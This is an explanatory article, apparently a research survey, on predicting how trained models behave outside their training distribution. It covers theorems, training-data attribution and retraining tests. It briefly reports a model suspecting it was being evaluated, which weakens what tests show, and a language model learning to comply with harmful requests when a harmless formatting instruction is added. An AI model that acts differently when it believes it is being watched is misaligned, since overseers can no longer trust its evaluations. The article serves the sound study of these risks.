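# Predicting out-of-distribution behaviour with learning theory and training-data attribution

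## Why good test results leave behaviour on new inputs open

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples of the same sort as those it was trained on. Predicting out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour means saying in advance what the model will do on inputs of a sort that its training data contained very rarely or not at all. The training examples seldom determine this, because many different models can answer all of them correctly, pass every held-out test of the same sort, and still give different answers on new sorts of input.

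Researchers have approached this problem by proving theorems about extrapolation, tracing behaviours back to particular training examples, and measuring the model's internal geometry. Each approach produces a forecast, which is a prediction of how the model will behave on given OOD inputs, made before seeing the outcome. Many forecasts concern a change in the training data. The natural check for these is a retraining test, in which researchers make the change, train the model again, and measure whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

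### What training fixes and what it leaves free

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Even the small language model that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used for some of their experiments has about three million. Training looks for weights that do well on the examples, and for that it needs a measure of how badly a given setting does, the loss. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average over the n training examples of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer:

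L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its correct output. An example adds about 0.01 to the sum when the model assigns the correct output a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the step many thousands of times, usually computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples.

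Suppose a model computes the temperature of a room as a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers and a and b are the model's weights. In the training data both thermometers are always correct, so any weights with a + b = 1 give the right answer every time. The weights (1, 0) use only the first thermometer, (0, 1) use only the second, and (½, ½) average the two. If the second thermometer breaks and shows 0 in a room at 20 degrees, these three models output 20, 0 and 10. Tests with working thermometers can't distinguish the models, however many are run, because all three give the same correct answers.

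These models all fit the training data, so the starting weights determine which one training produces. If the readings are scaled so that their average square is 1, the squared-error loss is (a + b − 1)². Its slope is 2(a + b − 1) in both a and b, so every step changes the two weights by the same amount and a − b stays constant. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). Training that starts from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), a model that outputs 18 degrees when the second thermometer fails. Researchers use the term inductive bias for everything in the architecture, starting weights and training procedure that selects among solutions that fit the data equally well.

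The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss. It is the table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. At a minimum the slopes are all zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by roughly ½ δᵀHδ. In the thermometer model every entry of H equals 2. If a and b increase together, the loss curves upwards steeply. If a increases while b falls by the same amount, the curvature is zero and the loss does not change. Models that differ only along this flat direction agree in training but disagree when a thermometer breaks.

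Some flat directions don't affect the network's outputs at all. If a network multiplies its input by the product of two weights, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged on every possible input. So a forecaster who finds a flat direction still has to work out whether moving along it changes outputs outside the training data. The Hessian is also hard to compute in full because it has an entry for each pair of weights, which makes nine trillion entries for a model with three million weights. Practical methods have to approximate it.

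Bayesian statistics replaces the single trained setting of the weights with a probability distribution over all settings, called the posterior. It starts with a prior, a distribution φ(w) fixed before any data arrive, multiplies it by exp(−nL(w)), and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This shifts probability towards weights with low loss. In the thermometer example, more readings from working thermometers concentrate the posterior around the line a + b = 1, but the prior still determines the spread along that line, however many readings are added. In large networks, researchers mostly study a local posterior, which adds a penalty for distance from the trained weights and so covers only weights near them. Ordinary training returns only one setting of the weights. Wang and Murfet describe the claim that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis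 with some support, not a theorem.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as conversations showing the kind of replies the developer wants. The fine-tuning data may cover few subjects, but it changes weights that the model uses for every subject.

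### Inside and outside the training distribution

Here, a distribution is the source of the examples, and it gives every possible example a probability. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 fresh test examples from this source, its error rate on the source is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But this guarantee covers only the average over the source. An input that the source never produces doesn't count towards that average, so the model can do anything on it without changing the error rate.

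Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, illustrate this for language models with a small artificial language. Each sentence follows two rules, that it has equal numbers of a's and b's and that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training sentence begins that way, but a trained model will still continue it. It might add "bb", which would make the counts equal, or something else. The standard measure of fit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a model's average extra loss compared with a perfect copy of the source, with each sentence weighted by how often the source produces it. Sentences that begin with "abaa" have weight zero, so two models can both fit perfectly, even with infinite data, and continue the prompt differently.

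Learning theorists have traditionally asked whether a model that has reached the lowest possible training loss will also have a low test loss. Reizinger and colleagues argue that for large language models, researchers should assume that the test loss has also reached its minimum, a situation they call the saturation regime, and ask what else is true of the model. Measuring the test loss can't answer this question, because models that behave differently can all reach the same minimum.

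The boundary between inputs inside and outside the training distribution is sharp for an artificial grammar but blurred for a model trained on much of the web. Almost any string might occur somewhere in that model's training text, and a request that is new as a whole may consist of familiar parts. The boundary also depends on the stage of training, since questions about cooking are common in pretraining text but absent from a fine-tuning set of career advice. "Out of distribution" therefore has to include kinds of input that are very rare in training, and is a matter of degree.

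This blurring gives every string some probability, so the source has a unique best model, but test results can still fail to distinguish that model from others. Suppose two models agree everywhere except after one kind of prompt, which appears in one document in a billion, and one of them does far worse there, with 20 extra units of loss on each such document. Their average losses then differ by 0.00000002, and a test set of a million documents would contain no such prompt 999 times out of 1,000.

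Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this type for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They use a simplified source of text for which a perfectly fitting model has this ability. For any tolerance, they construct another model that fits within that tolerance but lacks the ability, provided that the prompts are long enough. The proof gives no reason to expect that training would find such a model. They attribute what real models do on such prompts to inductive biases, so a forecaster has to study those biases as well as the loss.

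### A task with two right answers

Experiments benefit from a case in which the boundary is exact and the competing solutions are known. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) built such a case from brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and Wang and Murfet reused it. The models are small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each receives a string of at most 40 opening and closing brackets and outputs True or False.

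The Equal-Count rule labels a string True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The Nested rule labels it True only if the brackets also pair up properly, as in a correct algebraic formula. Both rules can be checked with a running height that starts at zero, rises by one for each opening bracket and falls by one for each closing bracket. Equal-Count requires the height to end at zero. Nested also requires that it never fall below zero, because that would mean a bracket had closed before its partner opened.

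| String | Running height | Equal-Count | Nested | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes, with label True |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | Yes, with label False |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Yes, with label False |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

Li and colleagues generated a million training strings. Half satisfy both rules, equal counts and correct nesting, and are labelled True, while the rest satisfy neither and are labelled False. The researchers left out every string with equal counts but wrong nesting, so a model can correctly label all the training data and all the validation data from the same source by following either rule.

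Ten opening and ten closing brackets can be arranged in 184,756 different orders, of which only 16,796 nest properly. The other 167,960 are all missing from training, so a model could accept any combination of them and reject the rest without making a training error. Equal-Count, which accepts them all, and Nested, which rejects them all, are only the two simplest possibilities.

Li and colleagues test which rule a model has learned by running it on 1,000 of the missing strings. A model that follows Nested rejects them all, and one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all. They score the answers against Nested, so an OOD accuracy of 100% indicates Nested and 0% indicates Equal-Count. A score well between 0% and 100% means that the model follows neither rule consistently. The word "accuracy" is a little misleading, since nothing in the training data makes Nested the correct rule.

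The models come in many versions, which differ in the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the units that let a transformer relate one position in the string to another), the random starting weights, the order of the training data, and the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Some of the trained models follow one rule and some follow the other, so a researcher can try to predict which rule a given model will follow. The models are also small enough that a researcher can change the training strings, train a hundred new copies and count how many follow each rule.

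### The same problem in language models

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a well-behaved language model on a few thousand questions about careers, each with a plausible but wrong answer. The model could fit these examples by giving bad career advice and behaving normally otherwise, or by giving harmful answers about everything. Both behaviours fit every example in the fine-tuning set, just as Equal-Count and Nested both fit every training string. The two behaviours differ only on prompts outside that set, such as a medical question or a request for the model's opinion of human beings. A held-out test of more career questions would not distinguish them.

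The parallel is limited because the bracket task has two known candidates, and we can describe every string on which they differ. Nobody can list all the behaviours that fit a language model's fine-tuning data. A model may turn harmful on only some subjects, or in only a fraction of its answers. What it learned in pretraining, including from many texts about bad advice and the people who give it, also affects which way of fitting the fine-tuning examples is easiest to reach.

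A developer can widen the tests to other subjects, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation and that evaluations remain proxies. A model may also recognise that an input is a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that suspicion changes how a model acts, good behaviour under test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

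### What the forecasting tools take in and give out

Extrapolation theorems make assumptions about the type of model and the data, then either prove something about the model's outputs beyond the training range or prove that the assumptions do not determine those outputs. Training-data attribution takes a trained model, its training examples and a behaviour expressed as a number, and gives each example a score that estimates how much it contributed to that behaviour. Influence functions, one such method, estimate how the behaviour would change if a single example had slightly more or less weight in training.

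Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses the loss around a trained solution to derive the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how tightly the solution constrains the weights near it, and helps predict which of several equally good solutions the posterior will favour. The theory also provides susceptibilities, which estimate how much a measured property of a trained model will change if the training distribution shifts slightly towards chosen data. Sharpness measures report how fast the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed, and researchers have tried to use them to predict how well a model will handle unseen inputs.

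## Stating a forecast and deciding how to score it

The claim that training a model on bad career advice will make it harmful is too vague to score. It doesn't specify which model, how many retrained copies of it, which prompts, or how many harmful answers would make the claim true. Forecasters can make such a claim exact in three ways, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

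### Three kinds of forecast

A data-change forecast is a prediction of how a model's behaviour will shift if its training data change. For example, someone might predict that deleting 500 particular examples from a career-advice dataset will halve the rate of harmful answers to medical questions. Researchers can check this by retraining the model, provided that they train several copies on each version of the data.

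A solution forecast predicts which of several solutions training will reach on a fixed dataset. For the bracket task, the forecast might be that 70% of copies will follow the Nested rule and 30% the Equal-Count rule. Checking it requires training many copies on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples.

A single-model forecast predicts how one trained model will respond to one input. The forecaster may study the model's weights and its answers to other inputs, but may not run the model on this input until the forecast is recorded. One correct forecast could be luck, so testing a method requires many pairs of models and inputs.

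Solution forecasts matter because identical data can lead to very different models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test sentences of the same sort. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

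According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later studied the same 100 copies and found that those that generalised well and those that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This is a problem for any method that uses the curvature around one finished model, because the curvature describes that model's basin and gives no direct information about how likely the next training run is to end in the other one.

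A forecast of how changing the training data affects models on average can also be very accurate yet leave uncertain how a single model will behave. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) predicted the average output of image classifiers trained on new subsets of the training data, and the predictions correlated with the true averages at above 0.99. They stress that they are studying the whole class of models a training procedure can produce, not a specific model.

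Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster predicts a change in the bracket data will raise the share of copies following Nested from 60% to 80%, and that this data-change forecast is exactly right. A colleague then picks one of the new copies and asks whether it will accept `())(`. The forecaster can only say that it will reject the string with probability 80%, although this copy already follows one rule or the other.

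The Brier score measures what is missing. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If 80% of copies follow Nested, answering 80% for every copy scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Someone who could read each copy's rule from its weights would score 0, but might not know which training strings to change to make more copies follow Nested.

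### The retraining test and the linear datamodeling score

Training-data attribution mostly produces data-change forecasts, and the most direct way to get the scores is to retrain many times. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, and gave each classifier a random half of the photographs. For a given test photograph, they recorded how strongly each classifier favoured the right label over the best-placed wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula, the datamodel:

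predicted output for subset S = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summing over the examples i in S

The coefficient θᵢ is the score of training example i. The fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, on the assumption that the model's output on any one test photograph depends on only some of the training data. The researchers held some subsets out of the fitting and tested the formula on them.

They could train 40,000 of these classifiers a day on eight GPUs, so 300,000 took about a week. Nobody can retrain a large language model that often. Attribution methods that need less computing therefore estimate the scores from one or a few trained models, and researchers need a way to grade the estimates.

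Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. The researcher chooses a query, meaning an input and a numerical measure of the model's output on it, and draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size. The prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores τᵢ of the examples in it. The researcher then trains a model on each subset, measures its output f(Sⱼ) on the query, and computes

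LDS = rank correlation between Σ τᵢ (over i in Sⱼ) and f(Sⱼ), for j = 1, …, m

The final figure is the average over many queries. The rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, is 1 if predictions and outcomes put the subsets in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The numbers here are invented. A fine-tuning dataset has six examples, and an attribution method estimates how many percentage points each one adds to the rate of harmful answers: A 5, B 3, C 2, D 1, E 0 and F −1. A researcher draws five subsets of three examples and retrains the model ten times on each.

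| Subset | Examples | Sum of scores | Harmful answers, mean of ten retrainings | Harmful answers, first retraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 9 | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | A, C, F | 6 | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | B, C, E | 5 | 30% | 35% |
| 4 | B, D, F | 3 | 22% | 18% |
| 5 | C, E, F | 1 | 25% | 31% |

The sums rank the subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, from most to least harmful. The ten-run means rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four subsets are therefore one place out and subset 3 is in the right place. If d is the number of places by which a subset is out, the rank correlation for m subsets without ties is

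1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

A high LDS means that the predicted changes are in roughly the right order, but their sizes can still be wrong. In the example, the LDS is 0.8 even though the sums differ by at most 8 points and the actual rates by as much as 19. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the LDS. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlation in general, so it also reports the numerical error of its predictions. A developer who wants to know whether deleting some data will bring harmful answers below 1% needs the size as well as the order.

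The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up. Suppose two training examples are near-duplicates, so that deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both changes a lot. An accurate score for each example would be zero, so adding the scores would wrongly predict that deleting both has no effect.

Random halves of a dataset also differ from the changes developers want to make. A random half keeps about half of any large group of examples, whereas a developer may want to delete the whole group. With fine-tuned language models, researchers therefore often run the retraining test by deleting the highest-scoring examples all at once.

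### Why one retraining is not enough

The last column of the table shows the rates the researcher would have seen after only one retraining per subset. Those rates rank the subsets 2, 3, 5, 1, 4, and the rank correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The attribution scores are the same in both cases, and only the noise in the outcomes has changed.

The noise between training runs comes from their random seeds. In the bracket experiments of Li and colleagues, each model trains on 200,000 distinct strings five times, and a "shuffle seed" determines their order. How much the seeds matter depends on the task. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports runs of generative models that had to learn a parity rule, based on whether a count is odd or even. Close to the limit of what one type of model could learn, two of three runs learned the rule, while the third failed and memorised more of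 its training examples. On an easier version, all the runs learned the rule at nearly the same point in training.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how far this noise lowers the score. Let F(S) be the average output over all possible retrainings on subset S. Let λ be the variance between retrainings on the same subset, divided by the variance of F(S) between subsets. If a researcher averages R retrainings per subset, then

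measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and under a further assumption the result can be converted into a rank correlation. The estimated λ was 3.43 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With that λ, a method with a true correlation of 0.6 would appear to have a correlation of 0.29 with one retraining per subset, 0.46 with five and 0.55 with twenty. This error affects every subset, so adding more subsets doesn't remove it. λ was much smaller for two language models, at 0.19 for BERT on a language-inference task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

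The noise shrinks every method's correlation on the same query by the same factor, so it doesn't necessarily change which method scores highest. But it makes scores from different experiments hard to compare unless the experiments used the same number of retrainings.

The usual protocol requires many retrainings. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets and retrained several times on each. Five retrainings per subset would already make 500. Vary and colleagues use two retrainings per subset to estimate λ and then correct for it. This reproduced the standard five-retraining score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

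Attribution scores also vary from one training run to the next, because researchers compute them from a trained model. *f-INE* (2025) shows this for different orderings of the training data and proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish training with it from training without it. A simpler remedy is to average the scores from several trained models.

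Error bars can leave out the noise between training runs. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained OLMo 2, an open language model, after deleting random subsets of its preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The rate of harmful answers was 7.63% with nothing deleted, and 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67% after they deleted 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs. Their 95% intervals, about half a percentage point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not the training seed. There is no obvious reason for random deletion to raise the rate at 12,000 pairs and lower it at 30,000, so the differences are probably noise between training runs.

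*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by training 12 copies of the model for each change to the data, one for each combination of four sets of starting weights and three data orders.

### Forecasting the spread as well as the average

Averaging over seeds gives a stable target but discards information about how much individual models differ. Two datasets might both produce models that give harmful answers 10% of the time on average. With the first dataset, every model does so 10% of the time, while with the second, one model in ten always does and the rest never do. A developer who trains and releases a single model faces a very different risk in the two cases.

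In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution over models, and try to forecast how that distribution changes when the training data change. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs after training with and without it. They can measure this difference as a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

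In one experiment, small networks were fitted to a curve through a set of points, and their outputs were compared at one chosen input. Deleting the training point x₃₀ changed the average output most. Deleting x₃₁ changed the average only modestly, but the output then varied far more between networks. Ranking training points by their effect on the average would therefore put x₃₁ well below its real importance.

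The researchers then used influence functions to forecast such effects on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They looked for examples whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the forecast. They also retrained on random subsets of MNIST and of a dataset on concrete strength, and ranked the subsets once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 11% of their members for MNIST and 8% for concrete, about what unrelated rankings would share.

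Most attribution methods still can't forecast changes in variance well. In these tests, only unrolled differentiation could. It tracks how an example's weight affects every step of training, which takes a lot of compute.

Thinking in distributions also changed the interpretation of an earlier finding that influence functions fail to predict what happens when someone deletes a single training example and retrains. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same near-zero correlation on the concrete data when they compared individual runs. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90%. The forecasts had contained a real signal, but the effect of one example was tiny compared with the noise in a single run. These networks were all small enough to retrain hundreds of times, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

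### Baselines that a method has to beat

A change in behaviour after retraining doesn't show that the attribution scores were any good, since a simpler way of choosing the examples might have worked just as well.

Researchers first need to compare a method with random removal. Deleting data usually shortens training and leaves fewer examples, which can change behaviour regardless of which examples are removed. Paulo and colleagues checked the effect of training length separately by repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant. Even random changes can look successful. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30,000 random pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.63% to 4.96%.

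Text similarity is the next baseline, because influence scores are often high for training examples that merely share words with the query. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25 matched or beat influence methods at finding the training texts from which a model learned a fact. If BM25 finds the same examples as an influence method, the computationally heavy gradient calculations have added nothing.

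A language model can also read the training data and rate each example for the behaviour in question. This is an obvious method for developers to try, and it becomes harder to beat as language models improve. It outperformed Xiao and Aranguri's own method when they deleted only 3,000 pairs. Attribution is most useful when harmless-looking examples cause the behaviour, because a language model reading them would have no reason to flag them.

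For harmful behaviour, a harm classifier can be used to test the simple theory that the most harmful examples do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues use WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. It labels all their bad-advice examples unsafe, so they rank the examples by the probabilities behind the labels. They think better harmfulness baselines could exist, so beating this one doesn't rule out the theory.

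Solution forecasts and single-model forecasts have their own baseline, which is to forecast the overall frequency every time. In the earlier bracket example, this gave a Brier score of 0.16 without inspecting any model, so a method that inspects the weights has to score lower than that.

### Forecasts fixed in advance and explanations fitted afterwards

Many early papers on attribution showed the highest-scoring training examples and let readers judge whether they looked relevant. Park and colleagues say this kind of inspection is a useful sanity check but is often subjective and unreliable. People can usually find some connection between a behaviour and a list of examples, and no result would count as a failure.

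Xiao and Aranguri first grouped prompts and training pairs by similarity, and noticed that OLMo 2 had learned to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They also noticed training pairs that seemed to reward this. At that stage, their claim that these pairs caused the behaviour was an explanation of something they had already seen. They also forecast that deleting the pairs would make the behaviour rarer, a claim that retraining could have refuted.

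The data used to make a forecast also has to be separate from the data used to score it. Ilyas and colleagues did this by testing their datamodels on new subsets. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training data using 150 prompts written by a language model, and measured the results on 120 prompts from real users. Paulo and colleagues used their evaluation questions to compute the influence scores, which might have favoured examples relevant only to those questions. They therefore repeated the analysis, computing the scores from half of the questions and evaluating on the full set, and found the same pattern.

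A forecaster should also decide in advance how much data to delete, how many copies of the model to train, and what result would count as success. Xiao and Aranguri tried three deletion sizes, and a different method had the lowest harmful rate at each: the language-model judge at 3,000 pairs, a gradient-based method at 12,000, and their own method at 30,000. Someone who chose the size after seeing the results could have declared any of the three the winner.

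## What theorems say about behaviour outside the training range

A forecaster can sometimes predict a model's behaviour without measuring the trained model. If the forecaster knows the training data, architecture and training procedure, a theorem may put an upper limit on the model's error on out-of-distribution inputs, or even determine its outputs.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit for a classifier h that a developer trains on data from one source, S, and then uses on data from another, T. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer could have ended up with. For a neural network, this is every function that some setting of the weights produces. Then

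error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + D + J

D is a distance between the two sources. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on inputs from S and at some rate on inputs from T, and D is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. J is the joint error, the smallest total of error on S and error on T that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves J. Whenever h is wrong on an input from T, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's error on T is at most g's error on T plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on S. They can disagree on S only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on S is at most the sum of their errors on S. Since g's errors on S and T sum to J, h's error on T is at most its error on S plus D plus J.

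In an invented example, if h is wrong on 2% of inputs from S, D is 0.10 and J is 0.03, then h's error on T is at most 15%. But if S is the training source of the bracket task and T contains only the strings left out of S, Equal-Count and Nested never disagree on S and always disagree on T, so D is 1. The bound is then at least 100%, so it doesn't limit the error.

If only one new string in ten is of the missing kind, and H contains just these two rules, D falls to 0.1. With Nested as the correct rule, J is zero, and a model with no training errors has an error of at most 10% on T. This bound is the same for a model that follows Equal-Count, which would have an error of exactly 10%, and one that follows Nested, which would make no errors.

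Developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but they have to add a correction for sampling error:

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each source, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With 10,000 inputs from each source, a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the correction adds about 57 percentage points. With a VC dimension of three million, the correction exceeds 100 points unless the developer has more than two billion inputs from each source. Estimating J also requires correct labels from T, which the developer may not have.

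Even a tight bound would only limit how many errors the model makes. Researchers have had to assume much more about the model and the task to predict the model's actual answers.

### Straight lines from ReLU networks

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and an offset, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies what networks of these units predict for an input t·v as t grows, moving the input away from the origin in a fixed direction v.

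In a two-layer ReLU network with input tv, a hidden unit with weights u and offset b receives t(u·v) + b. Once t is large, the sign of u·v determines whether this total is positive, so each unit either stays at zero or grows linearly with t. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units, so it becomes linear in t.

Along any straight line out from the origin, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but a forecaster needs to know how soon. Xu and colleagues proved that the slope comes within ε of its final value once the distance from the origin is of order 1/ε. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared-error loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and trains in infinitely small steps. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted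 straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. If it continues past x = 1 with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2, it will output 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. Xu and colleagues found large errors on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Their networks extrapolated linear functions well and, with suitable training settings, did the same for the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

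Learning even a linear function requires the right training data. The networks provably learn it everywhere if there are enough training inputs and they cover all directions from the origin. The errors were much larger when the researchers held one input constant or allowed some inputs only negative values. The readings of the two working thermometers in the earlier example also don't cover all directions, because they are always equal and so lie on one line.

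Changing the architecture can change how a network is predicted to extrapolate. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring points in a graph such as a road map, to find shortest paths. The standard algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. A network with the "keep the smallest" step built in has to learn only the addition, which is linear. It extrapolated better than a network that summed over neighbours and had to learn the minimum. But designers can build in the right step only if they know roughly how to solve the task.

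### Kernel regression when the data shift

In the NTK regime, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity. It can be split into a set of patterns φᵢ(x), each with a strength ηᵢ, which also depend on the training distribution. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, write the correct function as a sum of these patterns, Σ aᵢφᵢ(x), and calculate what the method learns on average from P examples:

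f*(x) = Σ [Pηᵢ / (Pηᵢ + κ)] aᵢφᵢ(x)

The kernel, P and the regularisation strength determine κ. If P is 100 and κ is 1, the model learns a pattern of strength 0.1 at 91% of its correct size, and one of strength 0.001 at only 9%. The formula applies to every x, so it also predicts the average answer on OOD inputs.

Canatar and colleagues calculate the error on a new distribution using an overlap matrix, whose entries are the averages of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the new inputs. If the distribution hasn't changed, this is the identity matrix. A shift can raise the error, but it can also lower it if the new inputs fall mostly where the model has learned well. In linear regression, directions in which the training inputs never varied can leave an error that no amount of extra training data removes. For example, suppose two thermometers always matched in training, and the model learned to average them.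 If their readings later vary independently, with the same mean and variance s², and the first thermometer is always right, the average squared error is s²/2, however many matching readings the model was trained on.

The researchers tested the formula on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer. They searched for test distributions that made the predicted error especially low or high, and the networks' measured errors closely matched the predictions in both cases. They also used the formula to choose a better distribution for drawing 30 training examples. The chosen distribution favoured typical-looking digits and reduced the error, but a distribution chosen for one number of examples could do worse than the original when the networks were trained on more.

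These were mild shifts, since each new distribution only changed how often the same images appeared. The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous. The result applies to neural networks only while they behave like kernel regression, and the forecaster has to know the test distribution.

### A drift towards the average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each class.

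The researchers measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. Across eight datasets, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. The evidence is weaker for text than for images, because it comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews and the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. The network may have been less confident on those anyway.

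In Kang and colleagues' explanation of the drift, unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that match the later layers' weights poorly, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant offsets, which after training add up to roughly the optimal constant solution. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that outputs follow straight lines, because their inputs grow without limit along a ray, while Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size.

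A developer can use the drift to make a model cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the constant solution is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became stranger. Standard classifiers, whose constant solution never favours abstaining, almost never abstained.

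The drift did not occur in two of their tests. Digit images deliberately altered to fool a classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant and produced larger internal signals instead of smaller ones. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they were speckled with noise. With noise, it guessed higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

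### A preference for low-degree functions

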